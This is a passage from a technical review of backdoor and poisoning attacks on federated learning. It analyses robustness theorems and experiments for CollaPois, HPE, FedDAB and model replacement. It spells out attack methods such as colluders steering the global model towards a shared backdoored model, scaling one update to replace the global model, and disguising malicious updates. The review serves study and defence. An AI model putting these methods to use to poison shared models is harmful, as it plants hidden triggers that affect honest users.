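Here $\delta = m/n$ is the share of compromised clients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise from training on random batches, $\Phi$ is how far the benign loss starts above its minimum, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. As $T$ grows, all terms except the first again shrink to zero.

Allouah and colleagues instead replace each update with the average of the $n-m$ updates nearest to it, counting itself. This mixing involves no shuffling, so with full gradients the guarantee holds in every run, not just on average. The new coefficient is at most $\frac{8m}{n-m}(\kappa+1)$. For the median with one compromised client in 100, this lowers $\kappa$ from about 1.02 to 0.16. With ten in 100, the bound is 2.0, which is worse than the 1.27 without mixing. At that share, the bound is an improvement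 only for rules whose $\kappa$ exceeds 8. Mixing still improved the median's accuracy in their experiments with four compromised clients out of 17, so the bound probably understates the benefit.

### Why some error always remains

Suppose that 90 of 100 clients send 0 and the other ten send 1. If those ten are compromised, every benign client sent 0, so a robust rule must return 0. But the ten may instead be honest clients with unusual data, and ten of the clients that sent 0 may be compromised. The benign average is then 10/90, or 0.111, and the benign variance is 0.0988. The server has received the same numbers, so the rule still returns 0, with a squared error of 0.0123. Hence $\kappa$ is at least 0.0123/0.0988 = 0.125. For general $m$ and $n$, the same calculation gives $m/(n-2m)$, the minimum that Allouah and colleagues state for any rule.

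Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar limit for whole training runs. For any algorithm, there are client losses for which the expected squared slope of the benign loss stays at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$, however long training lasts. If every benign loss has curvature of at least $h$, the excess benign loss can be of order $\delta\zeta^2/h$. Bucketing and neighbour mixing both reach order $\delta\zeta^2$, so no other method can improve on them in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

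The limit disappears if the differences between benign clients' gradients shrink to zero as training proceeds. Karimireddy and colleagues also consider a condition in which $B^2\|\nabla L_B(w)\|^2$ replaces the constant $\zeta^2$, so that each benign client's gradient is zero wherever the average is zero. Training then reaches a stationary point of the benign loss, provided that $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$. With $c = 1$ and a tenth of the clients compromised, $B$ must be below 0.41, so client gradients must typically differ from their average by less than 41% of its length. They expect the gradients to agree at the optimum in overparameterised models, which can fit every client's data at once. These models also have the most directions in parameter space along which the benign loss is flat, so the strongest convergence guarantee applies where a backdoor reduces benign accuracy the least.

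### Rare inputs and the average loss

All these bounds concern the average loss over benign examples. Green cars make up 0.05% of the images in CIFAR-10, so if a model misclassifies all of them, they add 0.0005 times their average gradient to the gradient of this loss. Even if their average gradient were 100 times as long as $\zeta$, the contribution would be $0.05\,\zeta$, a quarter of what the trimmed mean's guarantee allows with one compromised client in 100. A pixel trigger contributes nothing. A model on which the attack always succeeds can therefore still satisfy the guarantee. Karimireddy and colleagues write that they focus on overall accuracy, "not on any subproblem", and call backdoors an open problem.

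The robustness coefficient partly restricts a backdoor attacker by limiting how far each round's aggregate can stray from the benign average. For the trimmed mean with ten compromised clients in 100, that distance is at most $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\zeta = 0.375\,\zeta$. In a direction where the benign loss is flat, errors with the same sign add up, so over 100 rounds with a step size of 0.1, the model could move by $3.75\,\zeta$ without changing that loss.

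A particular aggregation rule may do better than its coefficient implies. In the corner-pixel example, every benign client sends zero for the weight on the black pixel, so the median and the trimmed mean also return zero and a linear model never learns the trigger. In a deep network, though, flat directions usually combine many parameters, and benign updates vary in each parameter, so aggregating the parameters one at a time does not guarantee that the model won't learn the trigger.

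### When plain averaging has the better bound

Robust aggregation rules guard against arbitrary updates, which is more protection than the server needs if the attacker can only change labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of users in a large organisation who mark spam as legitimate mail to corrupt a shared filter. In the paper's model, compromised clients may change any fraction of their labels, but they do not alter their inputs and they follow the training procedure exactly.

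The analysis assumes that the benign loss is bounded below and has smooth gradients, that batch noise has bounded variance, and that no benign client's gradient is further than $\xi$ from the benign average. It also assumes that no poisoned client's gradient is further than some $A$ from the benign average, which separates this setting from the worst case.

They prove that a finite $A$ exists for softmax regression, a linear classifier that outputs class probabilities. For an example with features $x$, the gradient is $(p-y)x^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient's norm is at most $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$, whatever the label. For neural networks, they rely on experiments.

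If the assumption holds, the plain average differs from the benign average by at most $\delta A$. With a tenth of the clients compromised and $A = 2\zeta$, that is $0.2\,\zeta$. At this share, no rule that guards against arbitrary updates can guarantee an error below $\sqrt{0.125}\,\zeta \approx 0.35\,\zeta$, so plain averaging has the better guarantee. At $A = 10\zeta$, the plain average can be off by $\zeta$, and a good robust rule has the better guarantee. The two bounds are equal at about $A = 3.5\zeta$.

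Greater heterogeneity favours the plain average, because it keeps the contributions of honest clients with unusual data. Peng and colleagues prove that, with enough heterogeneity, the plain average's error is of the smallest possible order, whatever the fraction of compromised clients. They report that their experiments, including runs with 10% of clients poisoned, agree with this.

"More robust" here refers only to error on the benign loss. A semantic backdoor that relabels green cars fits the paper's definition of label poisoning, and plain averaging passes its gradient to the global model at the full share $\delta$. A pixel trigger falls outside the definition because it changes the inputs. Replacing the trimmed mean with plain averaging because of this theorem may improve benign accuracy but lose whatever resistance the trimmed mean offered to the backdoor.

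Data poisoning becomes more powerful when the attacker can choose the inputs as well as the labels. The equivalence in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* depends on PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, under which a user who supplies enough consistent data very probably ends up with a model close to the one the data describe. This is true even if the user is malicious and the data describe a false model. The impossibility results for arbitrary updates therefore extend to data poisoning when the users' data are highly heterogeneous. This does not contradict Peng and colleagues, who exclude unlimited disturbances by assuming a finite $A$.

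### The regret bound in HPE

None of these theorems was designed for backdoors, but Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *HPE*, analyse a backdoor attack on federated self-supervised learning, where clients train an image encoder without labels and others later build classifiers on it. They claim that the benign loss still converges under their attack and present this as proof that the attack is stealthy.

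Their theorem concerns the average *regret*, the mean over $T$ rounds of the gap between the benign loss and its minimum. The malicious client minimises $(1-\mu)L_B + \mu L_A$, where $\mu$ is the weight of the attack loss, and the step size in round $t$ is $C/t^p$ with $p$ between 0 and 1. They assume that the benign loss is convex, that any two parameter settings are at most $D$ apart, and that the benign and attack gradients are no longer than $G_B$ and $G_A$. Dividing their printed bound by $T$ gives

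$$\frac{R(T)}{T} \le \frac{D^2}{2C(1-\mu)}\,T^{\,p-1} + \frac{\mu D G_A}{1-\mu} + \frac{C(G_B+G_A)^2}{2(1-\mu)(1-p)}\,T^{-p}.$$

The middle term does not shrink with more rounds. With $\mu = 0.1$, it stays at about $0.11\,DG_A$. Wang, Song and colleagues acknowledge that the bound "does not directly show convergence to zero". If the attack loss is also convex, the average regret of the combined loss does go to zero, and from this they conclude that the benign loss cannot grow uncontrollably. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is weaker than the theorem's claim that the average benign regret is zero.

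None of the assumptions removes the middle term. Take the earlier one-parameter example with equal curvatures, $L_B = w^2/2$ and $L_A = (w-1)^2/2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. Both losses are convex and have bounded gradients, yet training on the combined loss converges to $w = \mu$, where the benign loss is $\mu^2/2$. The average regret tends to 0.005 for $\mu = 0.1$ and to 0.125 for $\mu = 0.5$. The proof uses only the attack loss's bounded gradient and, later, its convexity. This example has both properties, so the stated assumptions do not support the theorem. The average regret would go to zero if $\mu$ shrank to zero slowly enough for training to follow, or if training reached a model that minimises both losses. Such a model can exist when the benign loss is flat in the direction that the backdoor requires.

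The proof also applies the malicious client's update directly to the global model, without averaging, which overstates the regret the attack causes. With five equally weighted clients that each take one step per round, averaging would reduce the weight of the attack loss from $\mu$ to $\mu/5$. In the example with $\mu = 0.5$, the regret would fall from 0.125 to 0.005.

The measurements support the claim of stealth better than the proof does. With one malicious client among five, clean accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +1.6 percentage points across eight pairs of training and test datasets, while attack success exceeded 91%. The apparent gains suggest that much of this variation is noise, but the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, another image dataset, one table lists 76.36% under attack and another lists 77.36% for what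 appears to be the same run. The unattacked model reached 77.23%, so it is unclear whether the attack raised or lowered accuracy. Heterogeneity reduced accuracy more than the attack did. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the unattacked model reached 68.95%, and the attack lowered that by another 1.5 points.

### The convergence theorem for FedDAB

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called FedDAB. To make benign updates more alike, clients add a term to their training loss that keeps their models' internal representations close to the global model's. The server discards updates with an unusual overall direction or an unusual pattern of signs, then clips the remaining ones to their median length.

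They claim convergence at a rate of $1/T$. The theorem assumes smooth benign losses, benign gradients no longer than $Z$ and bounded batch noise. If $k$ updates survive the filter, each client takes $E$ local steps of size $\eta_l$ and the server's learning rate is $\eta$, it states that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2 \le \frac{4k\Phi}{\eta T} + 4H_2 - 4H_1 + \frac{2k\ell H_1}{\eta},$$

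with $H_1 = (\eta_l E Z k)^2$ and $H_2 = 2Z^2(\tfrac12+k)^2 + 4Z^2k^2 + 4H_1$. Here $F$ is the training loss and $\Phi$ its initial excess over the optimum.

Only the first term shrinks as $T$ grows. The others include $8Z^2(\tfrac12+k)^2 + 16Z^2k^2$, which is at least $34Z^2$ even if only one update survives. With $k = 14$, the number of benign clients in the main experiments, it exceeds $4{,}800Z^2$. But if $F$ is the benign loss, the assumption on gradient length already keeps the left-hand side to at most $Z^2$, with or without training, so the theorem holds even for a model that never improves. The bound depends on the number of compromised clients only through $k$.

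Bounded heterogeneity enters through a different theorem, about a single round. If $m < n/(3+\varepsilon)$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, the local steps are small and the filter keeps at least $n-2m$ updates, the squared distance between the server's aggregate and the benign average is at most

$$\rho = \left(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\right)\left[\left(\frac2\varepsilon+1\right)(2\sigma^2+\zeta^2) + 8c^2\right],$$

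where $c$ is now the clipping length. Clipping alone keeps the aggregate no longer than $c$. If the benign average is no longer than $c$ either, the two are at most $2c$ apart, which makes the squared distance at most $4c^2$. A server that clipped every update to $c$ and filtered out none would also meet this bound.

The measured results are much better than the theorems guarantee. Zhang and colleagues trained 20 clients on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$, with 30% to 50% of them malicious. When all the attackers shared a trigger, the attack succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with almost 100% under plain averaging. The model still classified 78% to 79% of the triggered images correctly, close to its accuracy on clean ones, and its accuracy curves resembled those of a run without attackers. The single-round theorem does not cover the runs with 40% and 50% malicious clients, because it requires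 that less than a third of clients be malicious.

At $\alpha = 0.1$, attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 6%, but the share of triggered images classified correctly fell to between 65% and 71%. The defence did much worse on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, where 40% to 45% of triggered tweets received the attacker's label. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues recorded attack success in the round with the highest test accuracy, so attack success may have been higher in other rounds.

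### Benign convergence as the attacker's goal

Wang, Song and colleagues offer benign convergence as evidence that an attack is hard to notice, and Zhang and colleagues as evidence that a defence works. A small benign slope is consistent with both claims. A robust aggregation rule that lets the backdoor through can even help the backdoor attacker, because it protects the main task against cruder attackers.

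To count against a backdoor, a theorem has to limit something that the attacker needs, such as the distance between the global model and the model that the benign clients would have trained alone. Zhang and colleagues do give a limit on the square of this distance after $T$ rounds:

$$4\tau\eta(\rho + 2\sigma^2)\left[\left(1+\frac1\tau\right)^T - 1\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1+3\eta^2\ell^2}.$$

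Since $\tau$ is below 1, the limit more than doubles every round. At the paper's learning rate of $\eta = 1$, it exceeds $10^{30}\rho$ after the 100 rounds of the CIFAR-10 experiments. The paper recommends lowering the learning rate over time, but the limit would still more than double every round, because $1 + 1/\tau$ stays above 2 for any positive $\eta$. Even a tight limit on this distance would not by itself bound the attack success rate, because a small move in a direction that affects only triggered inputs may be enough to change their labels.

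## Colluding clients that pull towards one shared poisoned model

Colluders can agree before training on the exact model they want the server to end up with. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, built an attack called CollaPois on this idea. The attacker pools data from the compromised clients, adds triggered examples with the chosen label, trains a backdoored model $X$ on all of it, and gives the same $X$ to every compromised client. When the server selects such a client $c$ in round $t$, the client does no training of its own and sends

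$$\Delta_t^c = \psi\,(X - w_t),$$

an update that points from the current global model straight to $X$. The factor $\psi$ is a random number between two constants $a$ and $b$, which were 0.9 and 1 in the main experiments. The attack also disguises these updates so that they resemble benign ones in direction and length.

In *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022), an earlier untargeted attack, fake clients sent enlarged updates that pointed towards a fixed model with low accuracy. $X$, by contrast, classifies ordinary inputs well. Early in training, $X$ is more accurate than the global model, so the malicious updates can raise benign accuracy while they plant the backdoor.

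### Scattered benign updates

CollaPois relies on benign updates cancelling each other. If 50 updates of length 1 all point the same way, their average also has length 1, but if every pair is at right angles, the average has length $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, trained a next-word model without attackers on posts from the forum Stack Overflow, with one client per author. With 50 clients per round, the updates were on average almost at right angles, and the length of their average fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of clients.

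Identical updates from colluders do not cancel when averaged. If seven of the 50 clients collude, they contribute 7/50 = 0.14 to the average, while the 43 benign clients together contribute $\sqrt{43}/50$, or 0.13. In a round of 5,000 clients, 71 colluders (1.4%) would be enough to match the benign clients. Real benign updates must share some direction, or training would make no progress, so this calculation understates the benign contribution in very large rounds.

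*How Much Regularization Survives Averaging?* (2026) gives a measure of the cancellation, the reciprocal of a quantity called gradient diversity:

$$\frac{\left\|\sum_k \Delta_k\right\|^2}{\sum_k \|\Delta_k\|^2}.$$

For $K$ clients, the squared norm of the summed updates divided by the sum of their squared norms equals $K$ when all updates are identical and 1 when they are at right angles to each other. This ratio falls below 1 when the updates conflict. In the three-client example from the start, the updates +0.6, −0.2 and +0.1 give 0.25/0.41, or 0.61.

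Lai and colleagues measured the angles between updates on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. As $\alpha$ fell, the clients' data became more different and the angles between benign updates grew. Updates from clients that used ordinary data poisoning also spread apart, because each client trained on its own local data. CollaPois updates stayed aligned at every $\alpha$ because they depend only on $X$ and the global model.

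However, local training may be a larger source of the scatter than heterogeneous data. Charles and colleagues found that the average update shrank only slightly as more clients joined each round when each client sent a single gradient, but much more when clients trained locally before sending an update. If local training already puts benign updates nearly at right angles to one another, making the data more heterogeneous cannot scatter them much further.

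### Theorem 1: the minimum share of compromised clients

Lai and colleagues use the scatter to calculate how many compromised clients the attack needs. They count a round as successful if the global model moves closer to $X$. Their proof adds up how far each update moves the model in that direction, assuming that clipping has made all updates equally long apart from the factor $\psi$. The $m$ compromised clients contribute $m(a+b)/2$ on average. In the worst case every one of the $n-m$ benign clients pushes the model away from $X$, and benign client $i$ contributes $-\cos\beta_i$. The round succeeds if

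$$m\,\frac{a+b}{2} \ge (n-m)\,\mathbb{E}[\cos\beta].$$

They assume that $\beta$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, in radians. They then replace $\cos\beta$ with $1-\beta^2/2$, which has the mean $1-(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/2$. Solving for $m$ gives Theorem 1:

$$\frac{m}{n} \ge \frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}.$$

The approximation that replaces the cosine is accurate only for small angles. It reaches zero at 81°, while the cosine reaches zero at 90°. With $a = 0.9$, $b = 1$, a mean angle of 1.4 radians (80°) and a standard deviation of 0.1, the approximation gives a mean cosine of 0.015 and a minimum share of 0.03/1.93, or about 1.6%. The exact mean cosine of a normally distributed angle is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos\mu$, which is 0.169 here and gives a minimum share of 0.169/(0.95 + 0.169), or about 15%.

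The same comparison at other mean angles, with $\sigma$ still at 0.1, gives:

| Mean angle | Minimum share, Theorem 1 | Minimum share, exact cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (57°) | 34.3% | 36.1% |
| 1.2 (69°) | 22.4% | 27.5% |
| 1.4 (80°) | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| 1.5 (86°) | −15.9% | 6.9% |

Both columns fall as the angle grows, so fewer colluders are needed when benign updates are more scattered. A larger $\sigma$ also lowers both. The theorem's numbers are close to correct when benign updates are fairly well aligned, but they fail near right angles, where Charles and colleagues found most of the scatter, and at 86° the formula gives a negative share.

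Lai and colleagues acknowledge an error of order $\beta^4/24$ per client in their proof. At 1.4 radians, this is about 0.16, ten times the value they keep. They also report an approximation error of at most 2.23%, but this appears to cover only the error from replacing sums over clients with averages.

The theorem's definition of $\beta$ also conflicts with its proof. The theorem defines $\beta$ as the angle between a benign update and the combined malicious update, so a benign update at 80° would slightly help the attacker and there would be no minimum share. The minus sign in the proof makes sense only if $\beta$ is measured from the direction opposite to the combined malicious update.

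### One round and many rounds

Theorem 1 describes a single round in which every benign client works against the attacker. A smaller share of colluders can still succeed over many rounds if the benign updates do not consistently point in the same direction. Suppose the benign clients move the model 0.1 towards $X$ or 0.1 away from it, at random, and the colluders add 0.02 towards it every round. The model moves away from $X$ in about half the rounds. After 400 rounds, the colluders have moved the model 8 towards $X$, while the benign moves typically add up to about 0.1 × √400 = 2 in either direction.

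The colluders' effect accumulates only if their updates stay consistent between rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured this for untargeted attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. The server used the trimmed mean, and there was one fake client for every five genuine ones. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, one existing attack reversed the sign of only about 10% of the entries in its updates from one round to the next, and the model's test error was high. Later it reversed more than 40%, so updates from successive rounds cancelled each other out and the model became accurate.

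In the same test, the clients in Cao and Gong's attack always reversed more than 35% of the signs, although they aimed at a fixed model, possibly because their enlarged updates overshot it. A CollaPois client never sends an update longer than the full distance to $X$, so its signs should reverse less often.

Lai and colleagues state in an appendix that the shares they tested, between 0.1% and 1%, are below the minimum in Theorem 1, so their experiments do not test whether that minimum is correct. The results do suggest that real training rarely resembles the worst-case round, at least in the settings they tried.

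### Theorem 2: whether the global model ends near $X$

Theorem 2 bounds the distance between the global model and $X$. If $t'$ is the last earlier round in which compromised client $c$ took part, then

$$\|w_t - X\| \le \left(\frac1a - 1\right)\|\Delta_{t'}^c\| + \|\zeta\|,$$

where $\zeta$ is "a small error rate". With $a = 0.9$ the factor in brackets is 0.11. Lai and colleagues argue that both terms become tiny as training converges, which would leave the global model in a small region around $X$.

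The proof has two steps. By the definition of the malicious update, $X = w_{t'} + \Delta_{t'}^c/\psi$. Lai and colleagues then set

$$w_t = w_{t'} + \Delta_{t'}^c + \zeta$$

and subtract one equation from the other. This second equation has the global model move by the client's *whole* update, apart from a small error. The whole update covers at least 90% of the distance to $X$, so the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion. The only support they offer is that, by Theorem 1, the global model should become more poisoned.

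Federated averaging does not normally produce such a move. With 5,600 clients and 1% of them selected, a round has about 56 clients. If one parameter starts at 0, with $X = 1$ and $\psi = 0.95$, and one compromised client sends its update while 55 benign clients send zero, the server moves the parameter to 0.95/56 = 0.017. The equation in the proof puts it at 0.95 plus $\zeta$, so the equation holds only if $\zeta = -0.933$. The theorem then allows the parameter to be 1.04 from $X$, which is more than its starting distance of 1.

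*How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2022) introduced HNTroj, an earlier version of CollaPois that rests on the same bound and the same step in the proof. Five of the six CollaPois researchers worked on both papers. The earlier paper studied a system in which a network on the server generates a separate model for each client. Its bound concerns the model generated for the compromised client, and that model might plausibly follow the client's own updates. That assumption is much harder to defend for a global model that averages everyone's updates.

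The averaging rule itself gives a more useful condition. Let $\delta$ be the average share of compromised clients in a round, $\bar\psi$ the average of $\psi$, and $\bar g(w)$ the average benign update at $w$. Without clipping, the model stops moving on average where the two sides cancel:

$$\|X - w\| = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta\,\bar\psi}\,\|\bar g(w)\|.$$

With $\bar\psi = 0.95$, the distance from $X$ is about 104 times the length of the average benign update when 1% of clients are compromised, and 9.5 times when 10% are. The model therefore ends near $X$ only if the average benign update is very small there, which depends on the benign loss around $X$, as in the earlier quadratic example. $X$ may well meet this condition, because the attacker trains it to do well on ordinary inputs, but Theorem 2 does not require it to.

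### Attack success and benign accuracy without a defence

Lai and colleagues tested CollaPois on two datasets. They split Sentiment, which has more than a million tweets labelled positive or negative, among 5,600 clients, and FEMNIST, which has 805,263 images, among 3,400. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100, and the attacker controlled 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the clients.

The server selected 1% of clients per round, so compromised clients were often absent. On Sentiment, about 57% of rounds would include none of them if the attacker controlled 1% of clients, and about 95% if the attacker controlled 0.1%, or five clients. In *SoK*, a review of coordinated backdoor attacks, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) argue that a model's exposure depends on the actual sequence of malicious updates, not on the share of compromised clients.

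The attacker also had little data for $X$, which Lai and colleagues trained on the compromised clients' validation sets. These sets hold 15% of those clients' data. On FEMNIST, this is about 1,200 images when 1% of clients are compromised. With four compromised clients, the smallest share, it is only about 140 images for 62 kinds of character, so $X$ may not have been very accurate.

With 1% of clients compromised, CollaPois's attack success on Sentiment averaged 83.33% at $\alpha = 0.01$, 80.00% at $\alpha = 1$ and 79.89% at $\alpha = 100$. On FEMNIST it averaged 91.25%. CollaPois had higher attack success than data poisoning, model replacement and distributed triggers. Its attack success was 25.56% higher on average than that of data poisoning, the best of these three on Sentiment, and its benign accuracy was 1.94% higher.

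That comparison doesn't show how much the attack reduces benign accuracy, because data poisoning may itself reduce it. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, benign accuracy under HNTroj was on average 6.11 points below that of a model trained without an attack. Attack success ranged from 43.92% with one compromised client to 75.70% with 20. The researchers reasonably argue that the server would not notice the loss because it has no clean model for comparison, but users of the model would still get more wrong answers. The poisoned model $X$ reached only 74.26% on ordinary inputs, so drawing the global model towards it probably caused some of the loss.

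Attack success may look higher than it should because the formulas printed for CollaPois and HNTroj do not exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's class. On a two-class task with balanced labels, a clean model would then score about 50%, so 83.33% on Sentiment would be a smaller effect than it seems. At $\alpha = 0.01$, about half the clients would hold almost nothing but tweets with the attacker's label, and a clean model could show high attack success on all of them. On CIFAR-10, a clean model would score about 10%, so data poisoning with one compromised client, which reached 10.58%, may have planted no backdoor.

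### How much heterogeneity matters

The difference between 83.33% and 79.89% is small for a ten-thousandfold change in $\alpha$, but it is probably not noise, since Lai and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report variances of 0.01% to 0.03%. Nearly all of the difference occurs between $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$. They say the trend agrees with Theorem 1, and its direction does. However, under MetaFed, one of the two personalised training methods they tested, attack success rose slightly as the data became more alike. They attribute this to MetaFed passing knowledge between similar clients, which are rare when data differ greatly.

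Other attacks respond differently to heterogeneous data. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) used an attack in which each compromised client trains on its own poisoned data. They made half the clients in each round malicious and repeated every setting ten times with different data for the attackers. As the clients' data became more different, median attack success fell and results varied more between runs. They suggest that clients with skewed data overfit to their own features, which obscure the trigger. They also found that attackers could recover much of the lost success by adapting their local training.

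In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), by contrast, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 4.86% higher on average at $\alpha = 0.5$ than with identically distributed data, while benign accuracy was slightly lower and less steady. The effect of heterogeneous data on backdoors therefore varies. Such data help the attack most clearly when the colluders' updates stay aligned while benign updates scatter. Ordinary data poisoning can lose that advantage because differences in local data scatter the malicious updates too.

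### CollaPois under defences and over time

No defence that Lai and colleagues tried reliably stopped CollaPois while preserving benign accuracy. With 1% of clients compromised, attack success reached as high as 91.60% under norm clipping and 89.02% under a differential-privacy defence, which clips updates and adds noise.

Krum and the *robust learning rate* stopped the attack in many settings, but they lowered benign accuracy by an average of 24.93% and 61.53%, respectively. The robust learning rate reverses the server's step for a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. It probably lowers accuracy because benign updates are scattered, so honest clients disagree about many parameters and the server reverses useful steps as well. Krum can perform poorly on heterogeneous data even without an attack.

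When 1% of clients colluded, the best defense on FEMNIST combined MetaFed with clipping or differential privacy. Benign accuracy stayed high and average attack success fell, but the backdoor still affected more than 60% of benign clients.

The defences worked better when fewer clients were compromised. With 0.1% of clients compromised on FEMNIST, federated averaging with clipping or differential privacy held attack success to 4.55% even among the quarter of clients that the attack affected most, but benign accuracy dropped by 23.83%. Across all settings with that share of compromised clients, attack success in the most affected quarter still averaged 74.65%.

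Lai and colleagues also followed one FEMNIST run with $\alpha = 0.01$ and 1% of clients compromised. Under model replacement, benign accuracy jumped from 39.21% to 74.11% in one round, which an operator could easily notice. CollaPois caused no such jump, and its attack success fell by about 1% over 40 rounds, compared with 40% for model replacement. Lian and colleagues found no reported result for CollaPois after the attack stops, so its stability may depend on compromised clients continuing to send updates.

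### What averages across clients hide

Most papers report one attack success rate for the whole system. Lai and colleagues measured it for each client, using the client's own test data and local model. They ranked benign clients by the sum of benign accuracy and attack success and divided them into four groups. They also measured how closely each group's mix of labels matched the data used to train $X$, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With federated averaging and the differential-privacy defence on FEMNIST, they found:

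| Benign clients, most affected first | Attack success | Label similarity to the attacker's data |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.49% | 0.95 |
| Next 24% | 67.11% | 0.91 |
| Next 25% | 58.21% | 0.90 |
| Remaining 50% | 31.60% | 0.85 |

The average over all these clients is about 47%, which describes neither the clients on which the attack nearly always works nor the half on which it mostly fails. An average can also make a serious attack look weak. With 0.5% of clients compromised, CollaPois achieved more than 70% attack success on 15% of benign clients under robust training. If the attack never succeeded on the other 85%, a 70% success rate on the 15% would average only 10.5% over all benign clients. Averages can hide losses in benign accuracy too, since an average loss of one point could mean a ten-point loss for a tenth of the clients and none for the rest.

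Ranking the clients partly by attack success exaggerates how much it varies between them. A FEMNIST client has only about 36 test images on average. If the true success rate were 47% for every client and the ranking used attack success alone, chance would still put the top 1% at about 70% and the bottom half at about 41%. The observed range is much wider, which suggests that the clients do differ. Some of the difference may come from clients whose images mostly belong to the attacker's class, since the printed formula counts those images as successes.

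Lai and colleagues attribute the differences to label similarity. They argue that clients with data like the attacker's produce updates that align with the malicious ones, so they pick up the backdoor more easily. The ordering in the table is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Under federated averaging, every selected client starts the round from the same global model, so the differences must come from local training or from the test inputs. The reported figures do not separate these two causes.

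Personalised training, in which each client keeps a model adapted to its own data, does not always protect honest clients from a backdoor. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports an experiment with four clients, one of them compromised. The training method averages the clients' encoders, the layers that turn an input into an internal representation, and this spread the backdoor to every client. In each of five runs, attack success on the honest clients was close to that on the compromised one, although with so few runs the statistical test used could not have detected a difference at the 5% level. Average attack success on the honest clients ranged from 14.1% to 100% across runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Under plain federated averaging, the mean was 94.9% and the standard deviation was 7.9 points.

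## Experiments without a defence and the measured cost in benign accuracy

CollaPois moves the global model to a backdoored model $X$ over many rounds. The attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues described in 2018 takes only one round. A single compromised client trains $X$ and enlarges its update enough that $X$ replaces the global model after averaging. Several later attacks, including some from 2026, use this step.

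### How one update replaces the global model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the averaging rule a little differently from the formula at the start. Their server multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, where $n$ counts all clients and not just the selected ones:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k\in S_t}\Delta_t^k.$$

Suppose the compromised client $c$ sends $\gamma(X - w_t)$, the difference between its model and the global model multiplied by a scale $\gamma$. Then

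$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\gamma\eta}{n}(X - w_t) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k\ne c}\Delta_t^k.$$

With $\gamma = n/\eta$, the first two terms sum to $X$. The last term is the step the benign clients would have produced anyway. Near convergence, their updates mostly cancel because they reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, so the new global model is almost exactly $X$. Early in training, the benign updates still point in similar directions, so the new global model is $X$ plus a sizeable benign step.

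A smaller scale $\gamma$ moves the global model only part of the way from $w_t$ to $X$. If the benign updates cancel, the new model is $(1-f)\,w_t + fX$, where $f = \gamma\eta/n$. For example, if full replacement needs a scale of 100 and the client uses 50, $f$ is one half and the new model is midway between $w_t$ and $X$.

For example, suppose one parameter has $w_t = 2.0$, $X = 3.0$ and $n/\eta = 100$, and the benign updates add up to +0.4. Without scaling, the compromised client sends +1.0 and the parameter moves to 2.0 + 1.4/100 = 2.014. Scaling the client's update by 50 moves the parameter to 2.504, and scaling it by 100 moves the parameter to 3.004.

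Attack success is not proportional to how far the parameters move towards $X$. On a word-prediction task where full replacement needed a scale of 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured high backdoor accuracy at smaller scales. Scales above 100, which overshoot $X$, did not ruin the model's accuracy on the main task.

Colluders selected in the same round can split the enlarged update, for instance by each sending half. If two of them each sent the full update, the parameter in the example would go to about 4.0.

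Full replacement gives the global model the same benign accuracy as $X$, apart from the effect of the small benign step. The loss in benign accuracy therefore depends on how good a model the attacker can train. The attacker starts from the current global model, which already contains what the benign clients have learned, and only has to add the backdoor without reducing benign accuracy.

### The 2018 experiments

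The first task was CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round, and $\alpha = 0.9$. The server's learning rate was 1, so it applied only a tenth of the average update, and the attacker had to scale its update by 100 to replace the global model. If the server had applied the whole average of ten equally weighted clients, a scale of 10 would have been enough.

The second task was to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Each of 83,293 users was a client, with 247 posts on average, and the server selected 100 clients per round. The backdoor made the model complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

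In word prediction, as on CIFAR-10, one compromised client in one round raised backdoor accuracy to nearly 100% without affecting the main task. Data poisoning by a single client in a single round failed to plant the backdoor at all.

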